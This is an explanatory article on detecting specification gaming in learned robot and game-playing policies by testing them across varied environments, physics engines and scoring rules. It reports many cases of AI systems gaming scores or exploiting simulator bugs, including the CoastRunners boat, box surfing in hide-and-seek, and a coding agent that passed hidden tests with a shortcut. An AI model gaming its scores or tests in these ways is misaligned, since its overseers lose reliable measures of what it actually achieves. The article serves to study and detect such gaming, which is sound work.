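# Testing learned policies in varied environments to detect specification gaming

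## Learned policies, simulated environments and specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that earns a high score under a task's stated rules without producing the outcome the task's designers intended. Learned policies are prone to it. A policy, usually called a controller in robotics, is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A training algorithm sets the details of a learned policy by trying out behaviour and keeping what scores well, and nobody has written down how the policy earns its score. A designer who sees only a high score therefore cannot tell whether a robot walks well or has found a trick that the scoring program rewards. One way to check is to run the policy in other environments, with different physics, layouts or starting conditions, and compare the results.

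### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine-learning systems that surprised their builders, gives the example of a cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives a positive number when an action brings it closer to the goal, such as setting the mug in the sink, and a negative number when it breaks the mug. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely. Over many batches, this pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour collects the largest total in the long run.

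Evolutionary algorithms produce policies by breeding. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain the idea with a legged robot. The researcher writes a fitness function, here the distance the robot covers before it falls, and tests a population of controllers. The algorithm breeds from the ones that travelled farthest, makes small random changes to the offspring, and tests those in turn. Fitness depends only on distance, so a controller that strides and one that lurches along on its knees get the same score if they travel equally far.

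The two methods use the same concepts, though the terms vary by field. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to an end condition, such as a fall or a time limit; papers on evolution call it a trial. The environment is the world the episode runs in, including its physics, layout and starting conditions. The score is the number the evaluation assigns to the episode, also called reward, return or fitness. The intended outcome is what the designers want the policy to achieve. For the legged robot, this is something like a steady walk, while the score is a distance in metres. Designers settle for distance because a computer can measure it automatically millions of times, whereas a person would have to watch the robot to judge whether its walk is steady.

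### Why simulators

Both kinds of training need a great many episodes. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players at hide-and-seek. Their standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth of six stages of play. Running that many episodes on one set of physical robots, at a minute each, would have taken about 250 years.

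Besides speed, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists safety as an advantage of simulation, since a robot that falls over in a simulator can't damage itself or hurt anyone nearby. For testing, the main advantage is control. An experimenter can return a simulated robot to exactly the same starting position, change only the friction of the floor, and run the episode again. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) lists training, controlled experiments and checks before physical deployment among the uses of simulation. Games are similarly useful to researchers, in that they cost little to run and can often run faster than real time.

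No simulator copies the world exactly, so a policy may perform differently in simulation than on the real system. This difference is called the reality gap. A simulator quirk is any single way in which a simulator behaves unlike the system it represents, such as a wall that objects can pass through. Most quirks do no harm, because most behaviour doesn't involve them. But a training run of a hundred million episodes is a long search for behaviour that scores well, and if passing through the wall scores well, the policy may learn to do it.

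### What counts as specification gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers and a good mark by copying a classmate's homework, but learns nothing.

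They also describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The score depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down also raises that face and is easier than stacking it, so the trained policy flipped the block instead. This is an exploit, a behaviour whose high score depends on a flaw in the scoring rule or on a simulator quirk.

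Whether a surprising behaviour counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the upturned block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The upturned block may please someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high scores, but it will not please someone who wants stacked blocks. A test for specification gaming therefore has to start with a statement of the intended outcome that is separate from the score.

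Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment, as well as the scoring rule, as part of the specification that a policy can game. Dharna and colleagues separate cases where the environment works as it should but the score measures the wrong thing from cases where the score is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the policy skip the hard part. Lehman and colleagues had made a similar distinction among their anecdotes in 2018, between "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", in which evolution turns up a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about.

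### A flawed score in a sound environment: CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the points would reflect the racing well enough, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

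The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish the course, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

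The game worked as designed. Its targets were meant to reappear, and the boat obeyed the same physics as every other boat. The mistake was treating points as a measure of how well the boat raced. Judged by score alone, the boat seemed to be doing very well, but a person watching a single episode would have seen the problem within a minute.

Even so, the layout of the course contributed to the result. Dharna and colleagues ask whether the policy would have learned to circle forever if the track had had no lagoon or the targets had been placed somewhat differently, and they answer "Likely not". This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible, because the scoring rule would have been just as faulty on another course but the fault might never have become apparent.

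Even careful designers may choose a poor score when policies rarely achieve the real aim during training. In NetHack, an old dungeon game, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A policy in training succeeds so rarely that it learns nothing from a reward for success alone. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which also rewards killing monsters, picking up gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a public NetHack competition in 2021, many of the high-scoring policies stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

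### A sound score in a flawed environment: hide-and-seek

In the hide-and-seek game of Baker and colleagues, one to three hiders face one to three seekers in a world simulated with MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how bodies move and collide. The world contains three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly arranged walls and rooms. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the rewards measure success at hide-and-seek well: the hiders receive 1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the reverse.

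The two teams trained against each other. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and get in over the top. By about 110 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move. The contest continued, although the researchers had expected it to end at that point. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

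Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let a player move by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. A seeker on top of a box, gripping it, could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. A person on a real crate can't do this, because they have to push against the floor or a wall to move. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built the shelter.

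The scoring rule worked correctly throughout, since a seeker that rode a box into the shelter did find the hiders. The fault was in the physics, and the players exploited such faults in other ways besides surfing. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Baker and colleagues count surfing as the fifth of the six stages of skill in their experiment, but their closing discussion also lists it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should rule out.

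Surfing emerged even though the number of boxes, their shapes, the walls and the starting positions all varied between training episodes. In the versions without walls, most of which also had less variety in other ways, play stopped at the second or fourth stage, without reaching surfing. Every version used the same rule for movement.

### Where the two sources meet

The distinction between a flawed score and a flawed environment matters mainly for the repair. Designers repair a score by changing what they reward, and an environment by fixing a bug or enforcing a limit they had taken for granted. Many cases would allow either repair. In an early build of the hide-and-seek game, the floor was endless, and the hiders learned to pick up a piece of wall and run away behind it, so they stayed hidden permanently. The researchers changed the environment by putting a boundary around the play area,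 and changed the score by adding a penalty for straying too far outside it.

Something similar happened in StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers were training policies to command small groups of soldiers. Scores rose, but when the team looked at the episodes, they saw soldiers running out of the zone that the policies controlled. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers changed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the same behaviour under flawed scores if the researchers had instead penalized the policy for leaving the zone. They call the border between the two groups "fuzzy", and a tester can start looking for an exploit without deciding which group it belongs to.

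### Three failures that look similar

A policy is overfitted to particular environments when it does the intended task where it trained but fails elsewhere, because training fitted it to details specific to those environments. Similarly, a driver who has learned only on mountain roads may drive badly on flat ones, and vice versa.

Ordinary incompetence means that the policy cannot do the task in a given situation and does nothing else useful there. A learner driver who stalls at every traffic light, for example, is not exploiting anything. When the incompetence appears only in unfamiliar surroundings, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it capability misgeneralization.

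Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. This can happen when pursuing the wrong goal produces the intended behavior during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a much-cited case in which a game-playing policy was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to head for the end of the level instead.

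*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single policy that shows the second and third of these failures. The policy learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the policy's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the policy avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

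In that last experiment the score fell as soon as the policy did the wrong thing, so the scoring rule was working, whereas in CoastRunners the wrong behaviour raised the score. This is the clearest difference between specification gaming and the other failures, but it is easy to see only when the tester already knows what the policy is doing. A surfing seeker moved to a simulator with correct physics could no longer surf, and might just look clumsy.

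Suppose a team has a walking policy that scores very well in one simulated environment. The team can test it again on a slope, on a slippery floor, from a thousand other starting positions or in a different physics engine. A lower score may mean that the policy was exploiting a flaw in the original environment, or only that a good walker met conditions it never trained on. If the score holds, the robot may really be walking, but the same flaw could also be present in every environment.

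## What each kind of variation can reveal

Some simple arithmetic shows when a change of environment can tell a policy that does the task from one that exploits a flaw.

### Score, achievement and gaming gain

For one policy in one environment, the score splits into two parts:

S = V + E

V is the score the policy would earn for how well it actually achieves the intended outcome. The gaming gain, E, is the amount by which the actual score, S, exceeds V. A walking robot that scores 0.95 with a gait that deserves 0.30 has a gaming gain of 0.65. The scoring program outputs only S, so to estimate V, someone has to watch episodes or measure the outcome in a way that doesn't share the score's flaw.

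Researchers have studied the same split in work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. They consider keeping only the candidates that score highest, some of which score well because they are good and others because their discrepancy is large. In a toy case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the discrepancy is random noise unrelated to the goal. If goal and noise vary equally among the candidates, about half of a winner's lead over the average is noise.

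The damage depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when discrepancies follow a normal distribution, harder selection weakens the link between measure and goal only very slowly. When they follow a power law with more extreme values than the goal has, the link can turn negative, so that candidates that score higher on the measure tend to be worse on the goal. They estimate that a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 may then mislead anyone who keeps fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates. Training selects far more harshly than that. Gains from gaming are probably closer to the power-law case, since most behaviour produces no gain and a working exploit can produce a very large one.

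These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That is doubtful for exploits. For example, a boat that circles a lagoon for points can't also finish the race. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy are rare. They also give an example with frequent extreme discrepancies in which optimizing the measure too far still harms the goal.

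In these models each candidate has a single discrepancy. A test in several environments gives it one gaming gain per environment, and the average score is

mean S = mean V + mean E

As the test adds environments, this average approaches the mean of V plus the mean of E over the environment distribution (all the environments the test could draw, weighted by their probabilities). Adding environments does not push the mean of E towards zero. If an exploit adds a gain g in a share p of environments and nothing elsewhere, the mean of E approaches p × g. Averaging therefore makes the exploit's contribution to the score small relative to g only if the exploit works in few environments.

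In the noise example, suppose V is the same in every environment and a candidate's gains in ten environments are independent. Averaging over the ten cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, which raises the real part of a winner's lead from a half to ten elevenths. But if each candidate has the same gain in all ten environments, averaging leaves the real part at a half.

### What the gap between test and deployment contains

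Designers want to know how much a policy will really achieve in deployment, and what they have is its score in a test. The difference follows from the equation above. In the test, mean S equals mean V plus mean E, and subtracting mean V in deployment from both sides gives

mean S (test) − mean V (deployment) = mean E (test) + [mean V (test) − mean V (deployment)]

The mean of E in the test is the effect of gaming. The bracketed term is the effect of changing environments. For example, a robot may actually walk better on the test floor than on the customer's carpet.

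The gap between a policy's test score and its performance in deployment doesn't by itself show whether the policy gamed the test. Suppose a policy scores 0.90 in the test and achieves 0.60 in deployment. It may have achieved 0.90 in the test without gaming and then met harder conditions, or it may have achieved 0.60 in both places and gained the other 0.30 of its test score by gaming. A policy can also game the test and show no gap. If it achieves 0.50 in the test, gains another 0.20 by gaming, and achieves 0.70 in an easier deployment, its test score equals its deployment performance.

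The division between the two terms, though not their total, also depends on how the designers state the intended outcome. A designer who wants seekers to find hiders by any means the simulator allows would count box surfing as V, and would then attribute the loss on moving to correct physics to the change of environment. A designer who wants only physically possible searching would count box surfing as E.

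For the equation to balance, E also has to include errors that count against the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. A robot policy puts a can in a basket and lets go. The engine wrongly computes that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall and removes the overlap in a single step. In one episode this threw the can out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, recorded a failure.

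The researchers replayed one policy's affected episodes with the ejection slowed down. Of 40 recorded failures, 21 became successes. Of 19 recorded successes, 10 became failures, since an ejected can may also land back in the basket. An average success rate can be nearly right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. Here 31 verdicts changed, but the success rate on the five tasks moved only from 83.1 to 87.3 percent.

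### A constructed example

In this invented example, a test has ten equally likely environments. An honest policy has a true performance of 0.70 in each environment and scores 0.70. Three exploiting policies have a true performance of only 0.30 in every environment, but score 0.95 wherever their exploit works. These three differ only in the number of environments where it works.

| Policy | Mean V | Mean score | Lowest score |
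|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exploit works in 1 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| Exploit works in 9 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.30 |
| Exploit works in 10 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a single environment where all three exploits work, every exploiter scores 0.95 and the honest policy scores 0.70. Averaged over all ten environments, the 1-in-10 exploiter falls to 0.365, well below the honest policy, but the 9-in-10 exploiter still wins with 0.885. An exploiter's average is 0.30 plus 0.65 times the share of environments where its exploit works, so it beats the honest policy when that share exceeds about 62 percent.

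The 9-in-10 exploiter's score drops to 0.30 in its worst environment, which reveals the exploit if the test includes that environment and someone checks the separate scores as well as the average. A real policy's V also varies, so one low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of an exploit. The last exploiter has no bad environment, so ten thousand more draws from the same distribution would leave its average at 0.95. Only a change to something all ten environments share could expose it.

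### What each change leaves in place

Testers can vary at least six things. Each change breaks the exploits that depended on the thing it alters, and leaves the rest working.

| What varies | Exploits it can expose | Exploits it shares with the original test, and so misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed and starting state | Memorized movements; tricks that need one particular starting position | Anything that works from most starting states, whether the flaw is in the layout, the physics or the score |
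| Physical parameters, such as friction, mass or delay | Tricks that need one exact value, such as a gait that balances only at a certain friction | Faults in the simulator's code and rules of movement; flawed scoring |
| Layout or scene | Routes and loops that depend on one map, such as a lagoon with reappearing targets | Physics common to every scene; scoring flaws that most layouts allow |
| Physics engine | Tricks that need one engine's treatment of contact, or the errors of a learned simulator | Flawed scoring; object shapes and control rules copied from the old simulator |
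| Scoring rule | Behaviour that meets the old rule's conditions without completing the task | Physics quirks, if the new rule reads the same simulated positions; conditions that both rules omit |
| Real system | Behaviour that needs a simulator quirk | Flawed scoring; peculiarities of the particular room or hardware |

### Starting states and layouts

Changing the starting states is the easiest variation to make, but often a weak one. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew new starting states for LIBERO, a popular benchmark for robot arms, using the benchmark's own generator. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point over 10,000 episodes per policy.

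That stability doesn't establish that the scores were sound, because new starting positions can't reveal whether a policy reads its instructions when those instructions stay the same. The same researchers built a small policy of about 90 million parameters with no component for reading language. It looked up each of LIBERO's fixed instructions by its number and came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four sets of tasks. People had taken high LIBERO scores as evidence that a policy understands instructions and has broad skill.

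CALVIN is a benchmark in which a robot arm carries out chains of five instructions at a table. The usual test takes place in a scene that the policy never trained in, but the released version always starts the blocks in the same positions, whereas in training they can start anywhere within a range. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from that range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14, and two others' averages fell by 0.75 and 0.50. New task sequences from the official generator changed the averages by at most 0.11. The held-out scene had varied the table but not the block positions, which the scores depended on. Jiang and colleagues call this overfitting, and the drop alone doesn't show that any policy had learned an exploit.

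Jiang and colleagues also varied a simulated block-stacking task in several ways. Reversing the instruction, so that the yellow block had to go on the green one, hurt the two lower-scoring policies most. The two higher-scoring policies handled the reversal but did much worse when the target block stood on another block instead of the table. A tester who tried only the reversed instruction would have missed this weakness. A single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned to act as if every block were on the table.

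Varying the layout does not reveal exploits that depend on something every layout shares, such as the movement rule behind box surfing. Similarly, the simulated robots in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) could slide along walls even in unseen scenes, because every scene used the same collision rule.

### Physics and simulators

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy trained in a slightly faulty simulator can exploit the simulator's modelling errors and behave in ways that damage the robot. They counter this with domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. This works against policies that work only at one particular value of friction or mass, but does less against faults that don't depend on the parameters.

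Zhou and colleagues' work on the thrown can offers an unusually direct comparison between changing an object's mass and changing the physics engine. They placed the can in its basket in 300 slightly different poses, without a robot. PhysX threw it out in 91 percent of them, and in 90 percent when the can was ten times as heavy or when the engine ran extra rounds of calculation per step. In MuJoCo, the engine behind hide-and-seek, the figure was 5 percent at the default settings. A tester who varied only the can's mass would have concluded that cans don't stay in baskets, while changing the engine exposed the fault. This fault lowered policies' scores, but an exploit that relied on the same code would survive a change of mass equally well.

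A difference between engines doesn't show which one is wrong, or in which direction. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the PhysX fault, one policy's successes on the affected tasks rose from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes. The ranking of five policies also began to match their ranking on a real robot. Settings within an engine matter too. A shorter contact time in MuJoCo raised its share of thrown cans from 5 to 42 percent.

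The contrast can be even larger when the simulator is itself a neural network trained on recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes such simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, learned from 10,000 rows of recorded data that included no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in an ordinary physics engine. Running more episodes in the learned simulators would have done little to reveal the problem, because even when given the true history just before a real fall, the simulators predicted the fall in only 0 to 12 percent of cases. Training had also driven the policies towards states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a reference policy, where the simulators had little basis for their predictions.

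Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a policy trained inside a learned model of the video game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and even extinguished fireballs as they formed. These movements do not have that effect in the real game, so testing the policy there exposes the exploit.

Switching to a new engine doesn't correct a flawed score, and the new version may keep more of the old simulator than the tester expects. For example, if someone rebuilt hide-and-seek in another engine but kept its movement rule, the seekers could probably still surf on boxes.

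### Scoring rules and real hardware

One can test a scoring rule by scoring the same episodes a second way, without changing the policy or the simulator. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three robot benchmarks that use a success checker, a short program written for each task, to decide whether an episode counts as a success. A language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations in which the checker's result might not match the instruction. The system then built those situations in the unmodified simulator, and a separate model judged from pictures whether the robot had done what the instruction asked.

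They found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of them, the checker accepted something that didn't fulfil the instruction. For example, one task requires the robot to place an object on a stand. Its checker tests whether the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and whether the robot has sent the command to open its grippers. It accepted a mouse that the gripper was still holding 21 centimetres above the stand. The benchmark's own demonstrations had never produced such a state, so the checker had looked correct. In the other 21 defects, the checker rejected valid work.

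A constructed situation can show that a checker can be fooled, but not that any policy has learned to fool it. Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checkers and rescored episodes from released policies. The original and repaired checkers disagreed on up to 9.1 percent of a policy's episodes. Some of these were legitimate successes that the original checker had rejected, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate of gaming, but it is large enough to matter when comparing policies whose scores are a few points apart.

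In one StarCraft II case, a second score would have exposed specification gaming that testing on a new map might well have missed. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers rewarded policies for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, and the policies learned what looked like a deliberate tactic of letting the shields recover and damaging them again instead of destroying the units. This tactic is possible on any map with such units, but a count of battles won would not have rewarded the delay.

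Testing on a real machine removes simulator quirks, but the machine's surroundings can have quirks of their own. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on physical hardware. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. It picked up signals from nearby computers that happened to be stable enough over the 2-millisecond measurement to satisfy the scoring rule. The circuit would have passed a repeat test on the same bench. Switching off the computers or measuring for longer would have been more informative.

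### Selecting policies and auditing them

Scores from several environments can be used to select policies or to audit them. In selection, the scores determine which policies are kept, either during training or when a team chooses among finished candidates. This can prevent an exploit. For example, the 1-in-10 exploiter scores lower than the honest policy and is discarded. In an audit, the team scores a policy it has already chosen in held-out environments, which weren't used to train or choose it. An audit doesn't improve the policy, but it can detect an exploit that selection missed.

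The environments used to train or choose a policy can't also show how well it does elsewhere. A policy observes its surroundings, so it may learn a different trick for each of ten training environments. Suppose that a policy with a V of 0.30 has done this, and that none of its tricks work elsewhere. It scores 0.95 in those ten environments, however many episodes the team runs, and 0.30 in new ones. Even without such tricks, the policy that wins a comparison has often made unusually large gains in the environments used to compare policies, so its average there is too high. Testing in new environments removes that advantage, but not gains that the policy makes everywhere.

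The same thing happens when a team uses its audit to make repairs. If the team keeps retraining a failed policy and testing it in the same held-out environments until a version passes, it has used those environments to select that version. It then needs new environments for an audit.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues make a related argument about designers of learning algorithms in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. A designer with a simulator can try unlimited variations of an algorithm, and so gradually builds knowledge of the test into it, often without meaning to. They propose drawing new test environments from a stated distribution. One example is a helicopter that has to hover in a different, unknown wind each time. They accept tailoring an algorithm to the conditions it is meant for, which they call fitting. Overfitting means tailoring it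 to the evaluation at the expense of those conditions.

If the distribution only approximates real conditions, a designer who knows it can still tailor the algorithm to the approximation. Whiteson and colleagues also describe a secret version, in which a trusted third party hides the distribution and the designer gets a fixed set of environments for tuning. This protects better against such tailoring, but they think it is practical mainly for competitions, because the distribution is hard to keep secret for years.

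Hidden tests don't expose gaming when they have the same weakness as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave programming problems to language-model agents and hid some of the test cases, since a program that games the visible ones should fail the rest. In three cases, Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both sets without solving the problem in general. The test cases for that problem were poorly distributed, and hiding some of them didn't fix that. Selection makes this failure more likely, because the exploits that survive it tend to work in most of the selection environments. A team that has selected over many layouts will therefore usually learn more from an audit with another physics engine or a second scoring rule than from one with more layouts.

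## Scoring candidate policies over several environments during training

Scoring every candidate policy in several environments during training can discourage exploits that work in only one of them, because such an exploit adds little to the policy's overall score. In evolutionary robotics and reinforcement learning experiments, policies trained in varied conditions usually do better in new conditions of the same kind, sometimes by a very large margin. But these experiments give little evidence about exploits that work in all the training conditions.

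### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a team has 100 equally good policies. Each policy's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.2, because some starting positions and floors are easier than others. The team runs every policy for 10 episodes and keeps the one with the highest average.

An average over n independent episodes has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n, or about 0.063 for 10 episodes. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 will lie about 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. The winner's score is therefore too high, on average, by

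2.51 × 0.2/√n

This comes to 0.16 with 10 episodes per policy and 0.05 with 100. The winning policy is no better than the other 99 and scored highest by chance. Statisticians call this selection bias.

With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the error at 10 episodes rises to about 0.20. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. In real training, later candidates descend from earlier ones, so their scores aren't independent and these figures are only a guide. Still, any method that keeps high-scoring candidates will keep some that scored well partly by luck.

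In evolutionary algorithms, a lucky score can also persist across generations. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, point out that some algorithms copy a successful controller into the next generation unchanged. If its old score is kept too, a controller that once met easy conditions can stay in the population for many generations. Pagliuca and Nolfi recommend rescoring the survivors each time conditions change.

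They also give all the candidates in a generation the same conditions, so that none wins by drawing easier ones. If half the variance in the example above came from differences in difficulty that affect every candidate equally, this would cut the error at 10 episodes from 0.16 to 0.11. The remaining error arises because some policies happen to suit the sampled environments. A policy with an exploit that works in those environments is an extreme case.

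### Which exploits an average removes

In the invented example from the previous section, an exploiting policy beats the honest one if its exploit works in more than about 62 percent of the sampled environments.

Suppose training comes across 1,000 policies whose exploits each work in one environment in ten, and one policy whose exploit works in nine in ten. The training algorithm scores every policy in environments drawn at random.

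| Environments per policy | Narrow exploiters that beat the honest policy, on average | Chance that the broad exploiter beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 of 1,000 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.01 of 1,000 | 99% |

Even five environments are enough to remove nearly all the narrow exploits. But the larger sample favors the broad exploit, because it reflects more reliably how often that exploit works.

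### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues give the general version of selection bias for policies trained in varied simulators. Let θ stand for the settings of a policy, and ξ for the physical parameters of one simulated environment, such as its masses and friction. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score in that environment, and J(θ) is its average over the whole environment distribution. Training can only use a sample of n environments, so it maximizes the sample average

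Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

The simulation optimization bias is the expected difference between the best sample average and the best true average:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Both maximums are taken over all possible policies. The bias can't be negative because, in any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the policy with the best true average. Over many samples, that policy's score averages out to its true value, so the highest scores must average at least that much.

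A similar argument shows that the expected best score can't rise as the sample grows. Leaving out each of eleven environments in turn gives eleven sets of ten. A policy's average over all eleven environments equals the mean of its averages over these sets. The best score on each set is at least as high as any given policy's score on it, so the mean of the eleven best scores is at least as high as the best average over all eleven environments. Each set is a random sample of ten, so the expected best score with eleven environments is no higher than with ten. The best true average doesn't depend on the sample, so the bias can't rise either.

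For example, suppose half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. One specialist policy scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, another does the reverse, and an all-rounder scores 0.6 on both. The all-rounder has the best true average, 0.6. In a sample of one floor, a specialist always scores highest, with 1. With two floors, the best score is a specialist's 1 if the floors are alike and the all-rounder's 0.6 if they differ, so the expected best score is 0.80. It falls to 0.75 with three floors and 0.725 with four. The bias shrinks from 0.4 with one floor to 0.125 with four, and each added floor reduces it by less.

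The formula covers only modelling errors that differ between the sampled environments. J(θ) is an average score, so it includes any points gained by gaming. If box surfing works in every environment, it raises both terms of the formula equally, and the bias can fall to zero even though the winning policy still uses the exploit.

### A stopping rule based on the bias

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how far a given policy's average score falls short of the best achievable average. Their algorithm, SPOTA, keeps training new policies until it is fairly confident that the gap is small. One round goes as follows:

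1. Draw a set of simulators with random physical parameters and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set of simulators. Starting from the candidate, train a reference policy on this new set. Repeat this several times to get several reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both. Record how much better the reference does in each simulator.
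4. If the candidate does better than a reference, look for another reference policy that beats it in that simulator. If there is none, record a difference of zero.
5. Resample the recorded differences many times to get an upper confidence limit on their mean.
6. Stop if this limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, start again with a new candidate and more simulators.

This comparison favours the reference policies because they were trained in the simulators used for the comparison, and the candidate wasn't. On average, this makes the estimated gap too large, which is the safer error. But reinforcement learning can produce a mediocre reference policy, which makes the candidate look better than it is.

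The check also requires a lot of simulated experience. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of that experience goes into training the policy the team will use. Muratore and colleagues accept this because putting all the experience into one policy would leave nothing to compare it with.

The experiments tested SPOTA on two physical machines. The Ball-Balancer is a plate that two motors tilt to bring a ball to its centre, and the Cart-Pole is a motorized cart that has to keep a pole upright. The experiments compared SPOTA with ordinary training in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values, and with EPOpt, which also trains on varied simulators but concentrates on those where the policy does badly. All training took place in simulation.

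In further simulated tests, the SPOTA and EPOpt policies, which were trained with varied physics, coped with a wider range of ball masses, friction and delays than the policies from ordinary training in a single simulator. Each policy was also run 40 times on the real Ball-Balancer and 10 times on the real Cart-Pole. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies mostly succeeded. The single-simulator policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed in all but 2 trials on the real Ball-Balancer and in every trial on the real Cart-Pole.

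Since EPOpt also mostly succeeded, the experiment is better evidence for varying the physics than for SPOTA's stopping rule. It also does not show that the failed policies had learned an exploit. Muratore and colleagues suggest that a wrong friction value may explain the failures on the Ball-Balancer, in which case the policies had overfitted to that value.

SPOTA also assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulators it samples, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. All their policies lost more performance on the real Cart-Pole than on the Ball-Balancer. They attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear, which more samples from the same simulator would not have introduced.

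### How many conditions, and how often to change them

A training run with a fixed computing budget can test each candidate more thoroughly only by trying fewer candidates. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, measured this trade-off on a simulated cart that balances two poles of different lengths. They varied the slope and friction of the surface and the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles. The score was the fraction of 1,000 time steps for which the cart stayed on its track with both poles up.

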